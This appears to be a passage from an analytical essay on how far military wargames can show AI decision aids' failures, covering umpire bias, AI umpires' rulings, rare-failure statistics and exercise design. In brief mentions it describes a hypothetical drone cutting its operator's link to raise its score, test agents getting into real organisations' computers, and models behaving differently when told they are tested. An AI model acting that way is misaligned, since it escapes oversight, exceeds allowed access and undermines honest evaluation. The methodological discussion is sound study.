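| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is conceivable | Consistent premises that lead to it | A drone that scores only for destroyed sites gains by cutting its operator's link |
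| It can occur under stated conditions | One well-recorded case that the exercise didn't produce by mistake | An officer defended Donovan's plan after his team had found the shortage |
| A factor makes it more likely | Similar groups with and without the factor, and enough runs | Students who had met one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next |
| It occurs at a given rate in use | A representative sample of real use, or exercise results weighted by real conditions | Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 sorties |

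One case is enough to show that a failure is possible. But organisers have to rule out game artifacts, the term Rubel (2006) uses in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* for faults in the exercise that distort cause and effect. For example, an umpire may read the wrong weapons table, or a software bug may put an enemy unit in the wrong place on the players' map. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, rejects the tempting excuse that such a bug represents the fog of war, unless the organisers had planned for it.

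An exercise that shows only that a failure is possible can still justify action. If a single run shows that an order to prepare a launcher can cause it to fire, as one did with Patriot in 2003, the army should fix the procedure without waiting to learn how often this happens. The rate matters more when the fix itself does harm, such as making crews distrust good advice.

### What wargamers claim for their games

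Rubel calls the knowledge that a wargame produces "indicative". At its best, a game points to possibilities and likely causal links, and somebody then has to judge whether they hold in the real world.

Rubel bases his argument on a ranking by John Hanley, another wargamer, which orders problems by how much people don't know about them. An engineer designing a bridge knows nearly everything that matters. A crew hunting a submarine may know only the probability that it is in a given area. In war, an opponent also makes free choices, and planners may not know which factors are important. Rubel argues that only gaming can illuminate some problems of this last kind, but that its results are as loosely structured as the problems.

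Some findings need less caution because they concern real rules, even though the scenario is invented. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive.

Rubel makes a similar exception for games about command and control. The ships in such a game are imaginary, but the players really pass reports and give orders. He accepts that researchers can treat this behaviour as experimental data, and that simple games run many times have produced valid statistics.

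His distinction is useful for exercises with AI. In the War College game of July 2025, the officers were real, Donovan was a real product, and the team took half an hour to notice the shortage. But the near-defeat depended on how the game turned moves into results, so the delay is better evidence about human-machine teams, although both come from a single run.

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, focus on how a game affects its players. Players have to act and then deal with the consequences, so a game is closer to real experience than a novel or a film. Perla and McGrady think this prepares leaders even for crises that differ from the one they played. They draw partly on neuroscience, but their evidence is thin, and they say one reading experiment "doesn't prove much".

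This emotional force also makes a designer's mistakes more persuasive. In Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack, the designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider a serious exaggeration. At that rate, one case leads to 10,000 new ones in the fourth round of infection, compared with 81 if each patient infects three others. Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the president, later told Congress about the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Their distress was no doubt real, but it depended partly on the infection rate the designers had chosen.

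Perla and McGrady also warn against the "sanitary fantasy", a game that leaves out embarrassing failures such as weapons that don't work as promised. A wargame in which the AI aid never makes a mistake has this fault. Players may not notice the omission, because everything they see during the game could be accurate.

Admiral Chester Nimitz gave wargaming its best-known endorsement when he said that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze tactics. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes him to show how much even crude games can teach. But Nimitz also said that officers at the college had played out the war in many different ways. With enough variety, some game will resemble what later happens. Playing many versions is a good way to prepare commanders, but nobody could have known beforehand which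 one would match the war.

### Umpires as players

Nobody has reliable tables for how often a staff will catch a new AI system's mistakes, so an umpire has to guess. The players then treat the guess as a fact and plan their next move around it.

In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods of adjudication fail on new problems like this one, for which there is little experience or data. One cause, he says, is the assumption that umpires are impartial controllers, when they are the game's "dominant players". He also criticises organisers for treating the players' decisions as the main result. The players' reasons are often more informative, because a decision may be a sensible response to an umpire's poor guess.

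Rubel saw how the way a game is run can create a false finding. In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, commanders with fast computer networks struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official assessment praised speed of command. But a small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. Real political leaders might have taken much longer, which would have removed much of the advantage of speed. The same mistake could make an AI planning tool look decisive if the umpires approve every plan as soon as it arrives.

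Counting events across several games doesn't solve the problem. Rubel imagines two games in which the players lose several ships of the same type. One game is designed to test the ships' defences, while in the other the umpires sink them to see how the staff handles bad news. Anyone who added up the losses would wrongly conclude that the ships were especially vulnerable. An army that counted AI failures across its wargames could make the same error, since organisers may have planted some of them.

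*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much results depend on the umpire. AI umpires ruled again on 378 scripted moves from nine runs of an exercise, using the same dice rolls. For one move, the player had claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the written rules, the move needed 9 and had a bonus of 2, so it succeeded with a total of 12. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could set its own target, it required 12 and gave no bonus, so the move failed.

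When judges ruled on the same moves a second time, those that started from the rulebook's figure and adjusted it changed 3 to 6% of outcomes, while those that set the figure themselves changed 14 to 16%. Replacing one company's AI with another's changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than having the same AI rule again. With only nine games, that difference could be due to chance. The method of judging therefore affected consistency more than the choice of judge did.

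A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the outcomes under the rulebook, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279, so organisers who checked just the total would have missed most of the changes.

Epstein's paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and his scripted players could not react to the rulings. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a rulebook can be consistently wrong. He didn't test human umpires, so his percentages don't apply to them. But staff colleges already use language models to recommend or calculate results, and they could easily repeat his test by having the model judge each turn twice.

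Using a computer model as the umpire can make a doubtful ruling harder to challenge. Compton and colleagues, who run wargames at the Naval War College, point out that players can question a human umpire's reasons but often accept a model's answer because it looks precise. This is automation bias, and it could affect the umpires even in a game meant to study it. Compton's group would use models before the game to prepare tables of likely results, then let people make the rulings.

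### When is a wargame valid?

In 2017 a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, tried to define a valid wargame. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) lists four conditions: the sponsor's objectives must suit gaming and determine the design, the players must follow the design, the report on the game must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid.

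None of these conditions requires the result to match the real world. A game about an AI aid could meet all four even if its designers had underestimated the aid's error rate by a factor of ten. The working group calls its definition necessary but insufficient, which is fair. One member, Gil Cardona, would count a game as valid if it satisfies the sponsor and meets the objectives, but that measures customer satisfaction more than external validity.

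The group's work on deception is more useful. The group treats a game that looks sound but misleads the person who has to decide as the opposite of a valid one. It borrows three risk factors from the history of scientific fraud: researchers think they already know the answer, their careers depend on it, and nobody expects to reproduce the experiment exactly. The group says all three are present in wargaming, though this doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. An officer who has spent years promoting an AI planning tool would be under the same pressures in a wargame that tests it.

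Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that an independent board review a wargame's assumptions, and that the sponsor play the enemy instead of the home side or an umpire. They also say it must be possible for the home side to lose. These recommendations are sensible, but they come from the judgment of experienced wargamers, who did not compare games run with and without them.

The Japanese navy's wargame before the battle of Midway shows why such rules are hard to apply. The umpires restored an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel thinks this was justified because the dice had produced a very improbable hit, though historians often treat it as cheating. He thinks the real mistake was ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers were waiting in ambush. A sponsor could also dismiss a warning by calling it a freak result, and an outsider could tell this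 from a justified correction only with a record of why the umpires intervened.

### The case for experimental wargames

Andrew Reddie, Erik Lin-Greenberg, Jacquelyn Schneider and their colleagues want researchers to run wargames as experiments, repeating a fairly simple crisis many times and changing one detail between groups of players. In one of Lin-Greenberg's games, for example, some players lost an aircraft with a crew and others lost a drone, and those who lost a drone tended to escalate less. If researchers assign players to the versions at random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the detail they changed.

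Compton and colleagues think that people who seek quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstand the method. They compare this to criticising a historian for not using statistical regression. In their view, a game's value lies in what players discuss and decide when something unexpected happens. Perla and McGrady also object on practical grounds that games with many players in one room are hard to repeat and cannot be replicated the way a computer simulation can.

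Supporters of experiments can reply that they want to know whether one factor changes people's decisions within the game, not to forecast a war. A comparison can show this even if the scenario never happens. Rubel already accepts this for command-and-control games. According to an article published by the Center for International Maritime Security, several games under the same rules could show how factors relate to one another, but running several large games is difficult.

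Cost is a strong argument for the traditional side. Suppose an army wants to test whether a new briefing cuts the share of teams that accept a flawed AI plan from 60% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a large effect, it would need about 40 teams with the briefing and 40 without, or 480 officers at six per team. Testing individual volunteers on a simpler problem would be much cheaper, but the result might not hold for a headquarters.

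Rubel also warns that players take more risks than they would with real lives at stake, so the rate of aggression in a game is not a reliable estimate of the real rate. A comparison between two groups of players is less affected if both are equally reckless, but the factor being tested might matter less to more careful people.

Compton and colleagues are right that a wargame can't show how often something will happen in war, but their argument is weaker against experiments on what makes a failure more likely. A large staff game may reveal a failure nobody had thought to look for, such as an officer defending a plan because a machine wrote it, and a simpler experiment can then test whether the machine's authorship was the cause.

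### Failures too rare to see

If a team fails on average once in 200 uses, it has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of getting through 20 independent runs without failing. An exercise of 20 clean runs therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the failure exists.

After n runs without a failure, organisers can calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

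| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

About 300 runs without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, about 473 runs are needed in total. Both figures assume that the exercise conditions match those of real use.

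They also assume the runs are independent, but runs by the same crew usually aren't. If 20 crews each do 15 runs, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs contain roughly as much information as 125 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 2.4%.

This method is impractical for measuring very rare failures. To show that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft less than once in 20,500 sorties, the army would have needed about 61,000 runs, each representing one sortie, with no friendly aircraft shot down.

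Organisers can plant errors in an exercise to see how people respond to failures that are rare in use. Suppose the aid gives wrong advice in 2% of cases and people accept that advice a quarter of the time. The team then fails in 0.5% of cases (0.02 × 0.25). Twenty ordinary runs of one case each would include 0.4 instances of wrong advice on average, too few to show how people respond. Planting one error in each run gives organisers 20 chances to observe the response. They still need the aid's real error rate to calculate how often the team will fail, and people may check more carefully in an exercise where errors are common.

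### Conditions too common in the exercise

Exercises usually contain far more trouble than ordinary use, because organisers don't want to spend a day watching nothing go wrong. Suppose that a team fails in 50% of situations where the enemy is jamming its communications and in 1% of clear ones. The overall rate depends on how common jamming is:

overall failure rate = (share jammed × 0.50) + (share clear × 0.01)

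If half of the runs in an exercise are jammed, the team fails in 25.5% of them overall. If only 2% of situations in actual use are jammed, the team will fail about 2% of the time. The failure rate in the exercise is about thirteen times the rate in use, although the team behaves the same way in both.

Organisers are still right to include so much jamming, because only two of 100 situations drawn from ordinary use would be jammed, too few to estimate how the team copes. But publishing only the overall failure rate of 25.5% is a mistake, because readers need the separate rates for jammed and clear situations to work out the result for the mixture they expect. If the enemy jammed 30% of situations during an offensive, for example, the overall failure rate would be 15.7%.

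An exercise with an unrealistic mix of jammed and clear situations can lead an army to buy the wrong aid. Suppose a rival aid leads to failure in 30% of jammed situations and 3% of clear ones.

| Share of situations jammed | Failures with the original aid | Failures with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the exercise) | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| 2% (ordinary use) | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The rival wins the exercise but does worse in ordinary use. It is the better choice only when more than about 9% of situations are jammed. A commander who expects heavy jamming might still sensibly buy it, and people can use the separate rates to debate that choice.

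### A targeting program that was confidently wrong

An Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program shows how badly a system can fail outside the conditions in which it worked. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in remarks that Defense One reported in December 2021. The program had worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the developers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time but gave its answers a confidence of 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

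A user who believed the program would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 identifications, but there would have been about 75. The user could not have told from the confidence figure that the conditions had changed. Organisers who used only the original angle would have missed the problem, however many times they ran the exercise.

The viewing angle and the number of missiles both changed, so the angle alone may not explain the failure, though people often cite it as the cause. To separate the two effects, the developers would have had to test one missile and several missiles at each angle. The figures were also rough, and Simpson didn't say how many images they were based on. The test is good evidence that a program can be very confident and mostly wrong after conditions change, but we can infer little from it about the accuracy of target-recognition systems in 2026, which use newer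 methods and different data.

### How to make an exercise stronger evidence

Before play begins, organisers should write down which of the four claims they want to support, because a game that umpires steer towards interesting problems can't also show which of two aids is better. Rubel wouldn't call an event a wargame if its only product is what people said around a table. The discussion may still suggest good ideas, but nobody has tested them against an opponent.

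The organisers also need to limit what any AI system in the exercise can access, because its actions can have effects outside the simulation. In 2026, test agents from some AI laboratories got into the computers of real organisations.

To learn whether an aid causes a failure, organisers need randomly assigned comparison groups like those suggested for the Donovan game. They should also keep the umpires from knowing which teams had the aid, since an umpire who admires the technology may judge plans made with it too leniently.

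Umpires should record their assumptions during play. Epstein reports that *Wargame Pathologies*, a study from the research organisation CNA, describes a "hand wave" in which events break the game's own rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. An umpire might write, "I assumed the staff would notice the fuel shortage within a day." Another umpire could then change one day to three and see whether the plan still worked. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any questionable assumption.

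Organisers can run the same scenario with new teams to see how much people vary, or give the same moves to a new umpire to see how much the rulings vary. If they change both at once, they can't tell which change caused a different result. When a language model takes part, they should also vary the wording of its prompts, because a model may behave differently if it is told that it is being tested.

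The scoring criteria, the number of runs and the results for every tool should be public, since the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck. Epstein also recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One published finding from the exercise he studied rested on only 15 rulings, and most of his AI judges changed how often the event behind it occurred. Where secrecy prevents full publication, an independent board could check the records and publish its opinion of them.

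Comparing an estimated rate with field data is the hardest of these practices, but it is the only way to check whether the rate is right. In the jamming example, the estimate from the exercise is about 20 failures in 1,000 ordinary uses. If that rate is right, the actual number would usually fall between 11 and 29 because of chance variation. If the field records contain 60 failures, either jamming is more common than the army thought or the team is failing in a way that the exercise didn't include.

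Those records will be incomplete if they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may never learn that it was wrong, and a missed threat may not appear in the log. The army would therefore need people to review a random sample of cases, including ones where the operator agreed with the machine and nothing seemed to go wrong.
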